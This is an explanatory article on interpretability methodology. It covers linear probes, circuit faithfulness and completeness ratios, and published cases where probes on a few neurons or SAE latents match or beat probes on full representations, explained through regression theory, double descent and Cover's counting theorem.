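# When small probes beat full representations, and what this means for faithfulness metrics

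## What do probes, circuits and faithfulness scores measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what the network has computed and how. One common tool is the probe, a small supervised model that predicts some property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from these numbers. Another is the circuit, a subset of the network's parts that together carry out a task. With either tool, researchers often want to report how much of the whole a small part accounts for, and they usually do so by dividing the part's score by the whole's. The result makes sense as a proportion only if the part cannot outscore the whole, but probes on a few of the numbers sometimes outscore probes on the full list.

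### Activations and features

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. Most people in the field also call them "representations", as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers most often study the residual stream, a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 coordinates.

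In probing, a feature is any single number that a probe can take as input, though some authors reserve the word for directions that match a human concept. The simplest feature is a neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Principal components are another set of axes for the same vector. The first points in the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Rewriting a vector in terms of all the principal components loses no information.

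A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one recognisable concept, which neurons seldom do. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 64 times as many latents as the activation vector had coordinates. The rebuilt vectors missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the originals, so SAE latents represent the original activations closely but not exactly.

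### Probes and their scores

A linear probe has a simple form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, ŷ is the prediction, and W and b are the weights and offset that training adjusts. The function g returns its input unchanged when the target is a quantity and converts it to probabilities when the target is a category. For yes-or-no properties, the standard linear probe is logistic regression. Training the probe does not change the network under study.

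In a probing experiment with n labelled training examples, a full probe receives all p features of the representation, and a small probe receives only a chosen subset of k features.

The experiments in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are typical of current practice. They use four text-classification datasets, with up to 2,000 training examples and 500 test examples per class. The researchers first removed test texts that also appeared in the training set. For each task, they ranked SAE latents by how informative each latent's firing was about the class label, kept the top 1, 20 or 100, and fitted a logistic regression on those alone. For comparison, they fitted probes on the whole residual activation.

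That deletion matters because a probe can overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Its training score then overstates how well it has learned the property, and only a score on held-out test data shows how well it has. Regularisation is any method that limits how closely a probe fits its training data in order to improve its fit to new data, most often by penalising large weights.

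Papers report one of several scores for a probe. Accuracy is the fraction of correct predictions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes AUC as a measure of how well positives rank above negatives across thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For numerical targets, the usual score is R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. An R-squared of 0 means the probe does no better than predicting the mean, and the score can be negative on test data.

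A high probe score shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe for part of speech may instead be detecting something correlated with it, such as word frequency.

### Circuits and the faithfulness formula

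Researchers intervene on a network to find out what it uses. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components (or features) and whose edges carry information between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that move information between token positions, to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves what the head contributes to any sentence of that shape and removes what it contributes about these particular names. They left the MLP layers, the network's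 other main component, running as normal. The logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, averaged 3.56 for the full model. The circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as that gap of 0.46, a difference. Marks and colleagues turned it into a ratio with a floor:

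F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node's activation is replaced by its average. The function m gives average task performance when only the nodes in the brackets run normally. The numerator is the circuit's gain over a model whose nodes carry no information about the particular input, and the denominator is the full model's gain over the same baseline.

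Suppose the full model scores 5, the empty circuit scores 1 and the circuit scores 4. Then F = (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. By this measure, the circuit explains three quarters of the model's performance. Dividing 4 by 5 without subtracting the empty circuit's score would give 0.8, but the same method would give the empty circuit 0.2 even though it explains nothing.

In practice, faithfulness varies a great deal with circuit size. Marks and colleagues studied how a small language model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 nodes built from SAE latents and SAE reconstruction errors accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 nodes to account for half. The error nodes are coarse and high-dimensional, so the comparison somewhat overstates the SAE circuits' advantage. For one variant of the task, they chose a circuit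 small enough to label by hand, which had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted the ratio in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, because its values of 0 and 1 have fixed meanings. At 0 the circuit recovers none of the model's performance above the floor, and at 1 it matches the model. They also noticed that people use faithfulness for two purposes, so they built a summary for each. One averages F over many circuit sizes, and higher is better. The other averages the distance between F and 1, and the best value is 0. A circuit with F = 1.2 therefore improves the first summary and worsens the second. Such a value is possible even when the experiment uses no probe.

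F also depends on the details of the procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to how one ablates the rest of the model often change the score significantly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares keeping only a circuit's selected edges with the common shortcut of keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components. The shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

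### Two meanings of completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but includes only half the mechanism. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over.

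To fix this, they required the circuit to keep matching the model when both lose the same parts. That means |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, where C∖K is the circuit with K knocked out. Checking every subset of 26 heads is impractical, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A greedy search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. In a post on the forum LessWrong analysing these definitions, the researchers Niels and Iván observed that K can be empty. The gap is then just the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit cannot be complete in this sense.

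Other researchers measure completeness by removing the circuit and testing the rest of the model. Marks and colleagues define it as the faithfulness of the complement, M∖C. The ideal value is 0, because the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit. *RelP* (2025) follows the same convention, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a "completeness" of 0. The label is confusing because a low score is good. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares both usages and adopts a version of the removal test, citing concerns that the knockout test is unreliable when researchers sample too few subsets.

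Both tests catch the pair of parallel circuits, but they can give different results in other cases. Chen and colleagues show this with a component that fires only when two inputs are both present. A circuit containing just one of those inputs passes the removal test, because removing that input silences the component. The same circuit fails the knockout test because it cannot do the task by itself. A complement that cannot do the task is therefore weak evidence that the circuit contains everything the task needs.

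### How probing borrows the ratio

The same arithmetic works for probes if features take the place of nodes and a probe's test score takes the place of m. Write s(k) for the small probe's score, s(p) for the full probe's and s₀ for the floor, such as the accuracy of guessing. The ratio becomes

F = (s(k) − s₀) / (s(p) − s₀)

A version of this predates the circuit formula. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested whether a few concepts, each a direction in activation space, suffice to explain a classifier. They reduced each input to its scores on those concepts, used a mapping g to turn the scores back into a full activation vector, and let the rest of the network classify the result. Their "completeness score" is the highest accuracy above chance that any g can reach, divided by the network's own accuracy above chance.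 Despite its name, it has the form of a faithfulness score, and higher is better.

The definition allows any g, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the accuracy in the numerator as that of the best possible classifier given only the concept scores. Nobody can compute that accuracy, so Yeh and colleagues trained one particular g, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, and used its accuracy instead. *CEBaB* (2022) used the same method on a finite set of labelled texts and obtained scores above 0.9 for a set of four concepts: ambiance, food, service and noise. The published scores are therefore based on fitted predictors, although the definition calls for the best attainable one.

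*AdaptiveK* (2025), which introduces a type of SAE, uses a ratio without subtracting a floor. It divides the accuracy of a probe on the 1, 2 or 5 most relevant latents by the accuracy of a probe on the full set of SAE activations, and treats the result as a measure of how well the SAE concentrates information. The paper describes the full-activation accuracy as "establishing an upper bound".

In the circuit formula, m(C) and m(M) come from the same trained network, with some of its parts switched off for m(C). In these probing experiments, which borrow the ratio, researchers usually train a new probe for each subset (a refitted probe), so the numerator and denominator come from two separately trained models. They could instead use a fixed probe, which they train once on the full representation and reuse with the unwanted features blanked out.

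### Is the full representation an upper bound?

There is a good argument that it is. Take any predictor that uses only the k chosen features. The same predictor is available to someone who holds all p features, since they can ignore the rest. For a linear probe, ignoring a feature means giving it a weight of zero. Every score attainable from the subset is therefore attainable from the whole, and the best score from the whole is at least as high:

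best score from k features ≤ best score from all p features

The best score here means the population score, which the best predictor in a given class would reach with unlimited training data. Extra features may not raise this score, but they cannot lower it. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example in which the label is the parity of m independent coin flips, meaning whether the number of heads is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can still only guess the label, so the completeness score for those flips is 0. Adding the last flip raises the score to 1.

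The argument requires the larger class of predictors to contain the smaller one. This holds for neurons and principal components, because a linear probe on some of them is also a linear probe on the original activations. SAE latents are different because the encoder is nonlinear, so a linear probe on latents may compute something that no linear probe on the activations can. The best probe on all the latents still does at least as well as the best probe on any subset of them. But the best probe on the raw activations is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best probe on the latents only if the form of the activation probe is unrestricted.

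The inequality compares the best attainable scores, but published ratios compare the test scores of probes fitted to n examples, which may fall short of the best in their class. If chance accuracy is 0.50, a full probe reaches 0.85 on test data and a probe on 20 of the same features reaches 0.90, the ratio of their gains over chance is 0.40 / 0.35, or about 1.14. On the usual reading, those 20 features account for 114 per cent of what the representation holds. The full probe's inputs included the same 20 features, so it could have matched the small probe by setting every other weight to zero, but training did not produce those weights.

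## Where have small probes matched or beaten full ones?

Reversals as large as that example are rare in published work on neurons. A probe on a small share of the neurons often matches a probe on all of them, but when the small probe does better, the difference is often less than a percentage point. Larger leads occur mostly in experiments where nobody tuned the full probe or where the "small" feature set was not a subset of the "full" one.

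### Early comparisons on word labels

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared small and full probes on BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo (T-ELMo). They joined the activations from every layer into one vector of p neurons, where p was 9,984 for BERT and XLNet, 7,168 for T-ELMo and 3,072 for ELMo. The probes labelled each word with its part of speech, its semantic class, its position in a phrase (chunking) or its role in a detailed grammar called CCG, which has 1,272 labels. The training sets held 8,881 sentences for chunking and between 36,000 and 40,000 for each of the other tasks, so n, the number of labelled words, was many times p.

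They first trained a logistic regression on all the neurons and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. They then trained a new probe on the top-ranked neurons alone, adding 1 per cent of the neurons at a time until its accuracy was no more than half a percentage point below the full probe's. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for the full probe and then for the small one, with k in brackets. Bold marks cases where the small probe scored higher.

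| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.04, 95.86 (400) | 96.13, **96.49** (400) | 96.39, 96.07 (430) | 96.48, 96.22 (368) |
| Semantic class | 92.09, **92.12** (400) | 92.64, 92.62 (400) | 91.94, **91.97** (716) | 93.29, 93.17 (307) |
| Chunking | 95.01, 94.99 (1,000) | 94.62, 94.17 (1,000) | 93.43, 93.37 (860) | 93.14, 93.08 (983) |
| CCG | 92.16, **92.36** (1,500) | 92.55, 92.39 (1,500) | 91.70, 91.39 (2,365) | 91.19, 90.95 (1,014) |

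The small probe scored higher in 4 of the 16 cases, by at most 0.36 points, and lower in the other 12, by at most 0.45. (The largest loss, for XLNet on chunking, may be a misprint, since another table in the paper gives the full probe's accuracy as 94.15.) The stopping rule more or less guarantees near-ties, because the researchers kept adding neurons until they got one. The scores are averages of three runs and have no error bars, but the paper also reports results on development data, which give some idea of the noise. The small probe led in five cases there, but only one of them, XLNet on parts of speech, matched a lead on the test data. It is safest to call all 16 cases ties. When Durrani and colleagues relaxed the stopping rule to two points, which gave smaller subsets, the full probe scored higher in every comparison.

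The full probe's penalties were tuned with a formula that rewarded both accuracy and a wide gap between what the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons could do.

The two probes differed much more on a control task. Durrani and colleagues gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising which word has which tag. They subtracted accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real task to get a measure called selectivity, which was higher for the small probe in all 16 cases. For BERT and parts of speech, selectivity was 14.45 for the full probe and 31.68 for the small one, which means the full probe got about 82 per cent of the random tags right and the small probe about 64 per cent. Their accuracy on the real tags hardly differed, so dropping 96 per cent of the neurons mainly reduced the probe's capacity to memorise.

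These small probes were all refitted. The same paper also tests a fixed probe on the top 20 per cent of the neurons. On BERT and parts of speech, the fixed probe scored 90.16, while the refitted probe scored 95.86 with about a fifth as many neurons. The fixed probe was less accurate than the full one in all 16 cases, by 2 to 23 points. So the finding that 4 per cent of the neurons are enough holds only for a probe that can learn new weights for them.

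### Phrase structure, single neurons and attention heads

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) used the same ranking method to look for phrase structure. One task was a form of chunking, with 10,000 training sentences and 2,500 test sentences. On RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT with roughly 10,000 neurons, the full probe reached 95.9 per cent, and a probe on 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons did equally well. Top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked subsets all scored about the same. The small probe again matched the full one but did not beat it, and the full probe was untuned, because every probe had the same fixed penalty.

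Arps and colleagues' other main task was to predict the type of the smallest phrase that contains two given words. They trained on 100,000 word pairs, and the full probe, which received both words' activations from all layers, reached 84.4 per cent on RoBERTa. Probes on a single middle layer did better, at layers 4 and 5 of RoBERTa and at layers 6 to 8 of BERT, even though each received a subset of the full probe's input that was less than a tenth of its size. This is less likely to be a fluke because it happened at neighbouring layers in both models. But they used the same penalty however many inputs the probe had, and the full probe might have closed the gap if its penalty had been chosen separately. On chunking, no single layer beat the full set.

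*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested probes that used as few as one neuron. It covered seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is in French. The neurons came from MLP layers, which have 2,048 neurons each in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest. The paper scored probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. In the best layer for each property, the best single neuron reached an average F1 of about 0.83, and eight well-chosen neurons reached about 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the selection method.

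The table these scores come from doesn't include a full probe, so it can't show that a few neurons are enough, although people sometimes cite the scores as evidence of that. The table stops at eight neurons, with scores still rising. Where Gurnee and colleagues do mention larger probes, the small ones did worse. Small probes were poor at telling true factual statements from false ones, and accuracy kept improving until probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it was 90 per cent. Small probes also failed to match larger ones at detecting particular prefixes and suffixes. The researchers tuned their settings on only a small sample of models and properties and reused them everywhere else.

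In a smaller test, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, dropped nearly half of the 128 coordinates in one attention head's output without lowering the accuracy of a truthfulness probe. They then built larger probes by pooling the most accurate heads for each of 41 datasets. Taking more heads per dataset did not reliably help, and one or two usually worked best.

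### Predicting false answers before the model gives them

In recent experiments on larger models, small probes have beaten full ones by wider margins. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tried to predict whether Mistral, Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters would answer a factual question falsely, using only the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They scored each MLP neuron, in every layer, by how much its average contribution to the residual stream differed between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. In the main experiments, they kept the 4,096 top-scoring neurons in Mistral and Llama and the top 3,584 in Qwen, to match the number of coordinates in each model's residual stream.

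The table gives the AUC of linear probes on the 8,000 questions used for ranking. The researchers split these questions into three parts and always tested on a part they hadn't used to rank the neurons or train the probe.

| Probe's input | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
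| Residual stream, final layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| MLP output, final layer | 0.795 | 0.705 | 0.747 |

The top-ranked neurons beat the residual stream in all three models, though on Qwen their lead of 0.011 was no larger than the variation between the three splits. Their lead was clearer on TriviaQA, with about 9,700 training examples per model. The neurons scored 0.802 against the residual stream's 0.762 on Mistral, 0.742 against 0.720 on Qwen, and 0.768 against 0.749 on Llama, with standard deviations of about 0.005. On Llama, however, the final layer's MLP output beat both, at 0.783.

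Both probes had the same number of inputs, and the selected neurons came from many layers while the residual vector came from one, so none of these comparisons is between a part and a whole. The residual-stream probe was also easy to beat because it had a fixed penalty and unscaled inputs, and it read the last layer, which is not necessarily the best one. Derogar Odolou and colleagues later used the ranking questions to find the best layer for each model, restricted the neurons to layers up to that one, and replaced the linear probes with small neural networks. The neurons' lead over the residual stream on TriviaQA then shrank to between 0.002 and 0.010, which is a tie for Mistral and Llama.

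Their experiment on the number of neurons does compare parts with wholes, because each set contains all the smaller ones. The sets ranged from a single neuron to 1 per cent of the model's neurons, which is several thousand. On TriviaQA, the linear probe did best with 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for Qwen and Llama, and adding more brought no further gain. With just 16 neurons, it already scored slightly higher than the linear probe on the last layer's residual stream. This result is weaker than it looks, because the penalty was the same at every size and the peak is partly luck, being the best of many sizes scored on the same test questions.

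### Why random neurons do so well

In the table above, random neurons beat the top-ranked ones in all three models. This weakens the claim that the ranking found the neurons responsible for false answers.

To see whether this also happens with fewer neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested seven set sizes between 4 and 256. For each size, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size and in every model, with the largest lead in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the selected neurons kept a lead up to 64 neurons for Mistral and a slight lead up to 128 for Llama, but never led for Qwen.

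Redundancy would produce this pattern. Suppose every neuron carries the same faint signal plus its own independent noise, and the noise has 25 times the variance of the signal. Averaging k neurons leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by k, so the signal's share of the variance in the average is 1 / (1 + 25/k). That is 14 per cent for 4 neurons, 91 per cent for 256 and 99 per cent for 4,096. Any 256 neurons will therefore do nearly as well as all of them. With only 4 neurons, finding a few that are less noisy than the rest makes a big difference.

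Real neurons are not this uniform, but researchers have found similar behaviour in trained models. According to *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), random subsets of a layer perform about as well as the whole layer once they pass a certain size. Any two subsets of that size are also very similar to each other, and a probe on k random neurons scores about the same as a probe on the top k principal components. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for whether a sentence is grammatical work well on about 10 neurons, or 0.01 per cent of the total. Random subsets also contained this information, and the advantage of selected neurons was largest in the smallest sets. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, eight random neurons gave an average F1 of 0.755, far below the 0.89 or so for selected ones but well above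 the 0.573 for a single random neuron.

A strong small probe shows that its k features are enough to predict the property, but not that they are the only features that could. If random subsets of the same size do equally well, the selected features are not special. If the selected features do much better, the ranking has found neurons that are unusually informative about the property, though, as with any probe, the network may not use them. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the network used some of their neurons by switching them off. In the 70-million-parameter model, disabling one neuron that responded to French raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was only 0.2 per cent. Disabling single neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect.

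The random subsets need refitted probes too. With the fixed probe that Durrani and colleagues used, a random 20 per cent of BERT's neurons scored 28 per cent on parts of speech, against 90 per cent for the top-ranked neurons. This gap supports the ranking less than it appears to, because the probe had learned its weights with all the neurons present and the ranking put the neurons with the largest weights first. The low score shows that the full probe did not rely on the random neurons, but it doesn't show how much information a new probe could have extracted from them.

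### A sparse code that is larger than the original

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) reports a gain that resembles the small-probe effect. The study examined a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which here builds molecules step by step, using an embedding of 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules. A S and colleagues trained ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on squared weights, on 80 per cent of the molecules to predict eleven targets. For drug-likeness, a standard score calculated from a molecule's structure, the probe on the raw embedding reached an R-squared of 0.59. Replacing the embedding with the sparse code of an SAE raised the score by 0.033. They reported such a rise only for drug-likeness, and they describe no search for the best penalty on the raw embedding.

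However, the sparse code is larger than the raw embedding. About 64 latents are active for a typical molecule, but the active ones differ between molecules, and the probe received all 1,024, four times as many inputs as the probe on the raw embedding. The formula for drug-likeness is also nonlinear, and the SAE's nonlinear encoder may have put the property into a form that a linear probe can read. When A S and colleagues instead compressed the embedding into a smaller representation of 128 factors, even a nonlinear probe reached an R-squared of only 0.25.

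The linear probe scored 0.586 on drug-likeness when run on embeddings from the trained network, and 0.581 on embeddings from a network with the same architecture and random weights. Nearly all of what the probe could read was therefore available before any training on drug design, from the architecture and the description of the atoms the network takes as input.

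## Why can fewer features predict better?

A full probe can predict worse than a small one because it is trained on a limited number of noisy examples, so each unneeded feature gets a small random weight instead of zero. Across several hundred features, these weights add up to a large error on new data. A small probe avoids that error because the features it leaves out have zero weight from the start.

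Statisticians knew this long before anyone probed a neural network. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training examples. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, advised against using it on every available variable, because an equation with only a few of them usually predicts better. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, had already worked out that the number of variables should be a small fraction of the number of data points.

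### The cost of omitting a feature and the cost of including one

Suppose the target is a weighted sum of p features plus noise with variance σ². The features are independent of one another, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher picks k of them before seeing any data and fits a probe to n examples by least squares. Write ω for the variance that the omitted features contribute to the target. The probe's expected squared error on a new example is then

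error = (σ² + ω) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

as long as k is below n − 1. Breiman and Freedman derived this result, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give a short proof that also covers larger k.

The sum σ² + ω is the error that would remain if the probe had perfect weights for its k features. Because the features are independent, the probe can't use the ones it has to predict the omitted ones, so the omitted signal acts as extra noise. A full probe omits no features, so its ω is zero.

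The fraction (n − 1) / (n − k − 1) is the factor by which estimating the weights increases the expected prediction error. With a single feature, the expected squared error of its weight is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared feature values in the training set. That sum averages n, but its reciprocal averages 1/(n − 2), which is slightly more than 1/n, because unusually small sums raise the average more than unusually large ones lower it.

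With k features there is a further complication. Independent features always look somewhat correlated in a finite sample, and least squares can learn a feature's weight only from the part of it that the other k − 1 features don't reproduce. This leaves n − k + 1 examples' worth of variation instead of n, and the expected squared error of each weight becomes (σ² + ω) / (n − k − 1). There are k weights, so the total is

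(σ² + ω) × (1 + k / (n − k − 1))

which simplifies to the formula above.

Estimating a feature's weight adds the same expected error whether the feature is useful or useless. Adding a feature to a set of k therefore lowers the total expected error only if it accounts for more than (σ² + ω) / (n − k − 1) of the target's variance, where ω still includes the new feature's share. This threshold falls with more data, so weaker features become worth including.

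The formula assumes the researcher chose the features in advance. If the researcher chooses them using the same training examples, some will be kept because they happened to fit the noise, and the true error will be higher than the formula gives.

### A worked example with 768 features

Suppose a full probe uses all p = 768 features of GPT-2 small's residual stream to predict a target with variance 1, of which 0.6 is signal and 0.4 is noise. With unlimited data, it would reach an R-squared of 0.6. Suppose also that 20 features, fixed in advance, carry 0.5 of the 0.6, and the other 748 share the remaining 0.1. A small probe on those 20 can reach an R-squared of at most 0.5.

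The table gives the expected test R-squared of both probes. The estimation error is the part of the squared error that comes from imperfect weights.

| Training examples (n) | Full probe: estimation cost | Full probe: R-squared | Small probe: estimation cost | Small probe: R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.330 | −0.73 | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| 3,000 | 0.138 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.073 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
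| 20,000 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

At n = 1,000, errors in the full probe's weights add more than twice as much variance as the signal, so the probe does much worse than always predicting the mean. The small probe captures 0.1 less signal, but errors in its weights add almost no variance. By 5,000 examples, the full probe's weights are accurate enough that its extra signal outweighs the error they add.

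The two probes draw level at

n = k + 1 + (p − k) × (σ² + ω) / ω

where ω is the signal that the small probe omits. Here that is 21 + 748 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 3,761 examples, or about five for every feature. This is also the point at which the average omitted feature, with 0.1/748 of the variance, is just worth including. The less signal the small probe leaves out, the more data the full probe needs to overtake it.

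Much of the full probe's error at n = 1,000 comes from predicting on new inputs. In what statisticians call the fixed-design case, the test reuses the training inputs and only the noise is fresh. The probe's expected error would then be 0.4 × (1 + 768/1,000), or about 0.71, which gives an R-squared of 0.29 instead of −0.73. Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, compared fixed and random inputs in simulations and found that with random inputs, deleting variables helped more and the best subset was smaller. Interpretability researchers test their probes on new texts, so the random case applies.

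The formula also helps explain why Durrani and colleagues found so many ties, since they had many times more labelled words than neurons. With 50 examples per feature, the full probe's estimation error is only about 2 per cent of the noise variance, so dropping features gains little. The probes in their study were penalised classifiers, which the formula doesn't describe exactly, but the same reasoning applies.

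### What happens when features outnumber examples

As the number of features approaches the number of examples, n − k − 1 approaches zero and the expected error grows without limit. With as many weights as examples, least squares can fit every training target exactly, including its noise. Some combinations of features hardly vary within the training set, so fitting noise along them takes very large weights. New examples vary normally along these combinations, so those weights produce very large errors. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected error is infinite when the number of features is within one of n.

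Once features outnumber examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, arrives at this solution if all the weights start at zero. For a full probe whose features carry signal variance s, the formula that Belkin and colleagues derived becomes

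error = s × (1 − n/p) + σ² × (1 + n / (p − n − 1))

for p of at least n + 2. The term with s is the signal the probe misses because n examples cover only n of the p directions in which the features can vary. The term with σ² shrinks as p moves further above n. With more features available, the probe can fit the same noise using smaller weights, which do less harm on new data.

In the worked example, more data can therefore make the full probe worse. Its expected R-squared is 0.02 with 200 examples, −0.36 with 500 and −3.6 with 700. With 800 examples, just past the peak in error, it is −9.3, and with 1,000 it recovers to −0.73. From about 255 examples to about 1,280, the full probe does worse than always predicting the mean. The small probe's R-squared rises smoothly from 0.44 with 200 examples to 0.49 with 1,000, because its error peaks much earlier, at around 20 examples.

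The error can fall as features are added, rise to a peak when there are as many features as examples, and then fall again. This pattern, called double descent, attracted wide attention in 2019 because it also occurs in neural networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades further. Hastie and colleagues show that a well-chosen penalty on the weights removes the peak.

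In the second descent, error sometimes falls far enough that the full set of features predicts best. Whether it does depends largely on how the smaller sets are chosen, as an example from Belkin and colleagues shows. They take 100 features, 40 training examples, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If a researcher adds features in random order, using all 100 gives the lowest expected error, which is 0.67 by the formula. Predicting the mean gives 1.04.

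Suppose instead that the features differ in importance, with the squared weight of the j-th feature proportional to 1/j², and that the researcher adds the most important ones first. All 100 features still give 0.67, but the top 14 give 0.12. Belkin and colleagues call this "prescient" selection, because it requires knowing the true order of importance. A researcher who ranks features from data will get part of this advantage, depending on how accurate the ranking is.

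### Why classifiers can fit any labels

Most probes in interpretability are classifiers, and their test error has no formula this simple. But they have a threshold similar to the peak at p = n. Below a certain number of examples per feature, a linear classifier can usually separate the two classes in its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random.

In the 1960s, Thomas Cover worked out how often this is possible. Suppose there are n points in p dimensions, and every set of p or fewer of them is linearly independent. Each point gets one of two labels, so there are 2ⁿ labellings. Let C(n, p) be the number of labellings for which some flat boundary through the origin perfectly separates the two groups of points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation of C(n, p) that adds one point at a time.

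A boundary that separates the first n points puts the new point on one side or the other, so every separable labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, p − 1) labellings have this property. Therefore

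C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1)

A single point has two possible labels, and applying this rule repeatedly from there shows that C(n, p) is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "n − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to p − 1.

Of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, the fraction that a linear classifier can separate equals the chance of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. An offset, which lets the boundary miss the origin, adds one to p. For the four corners of a square, a line with an offset can separate all but two of the 16 labellings. In those two, diagonally opposite corners share a label and the two diagonal pairs have different labels.

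When n is no larger than p, n − 1 coin tosses cannot produce p heads, so the classifier can separate every labelling. When n is exactly 2p, it can separate half of them. In high dimensions, the share it can separate falls sharply around n = 2p. With 768 features, a linear classifier can separate practically every labelling of 1,000 examples, about 99 per cent of labellings of 1,450, about 5 per cent of labellings of 1,600 and practically none of 3,000. With 20 features, it can separate practically none of the labellings of 1,000 examples.

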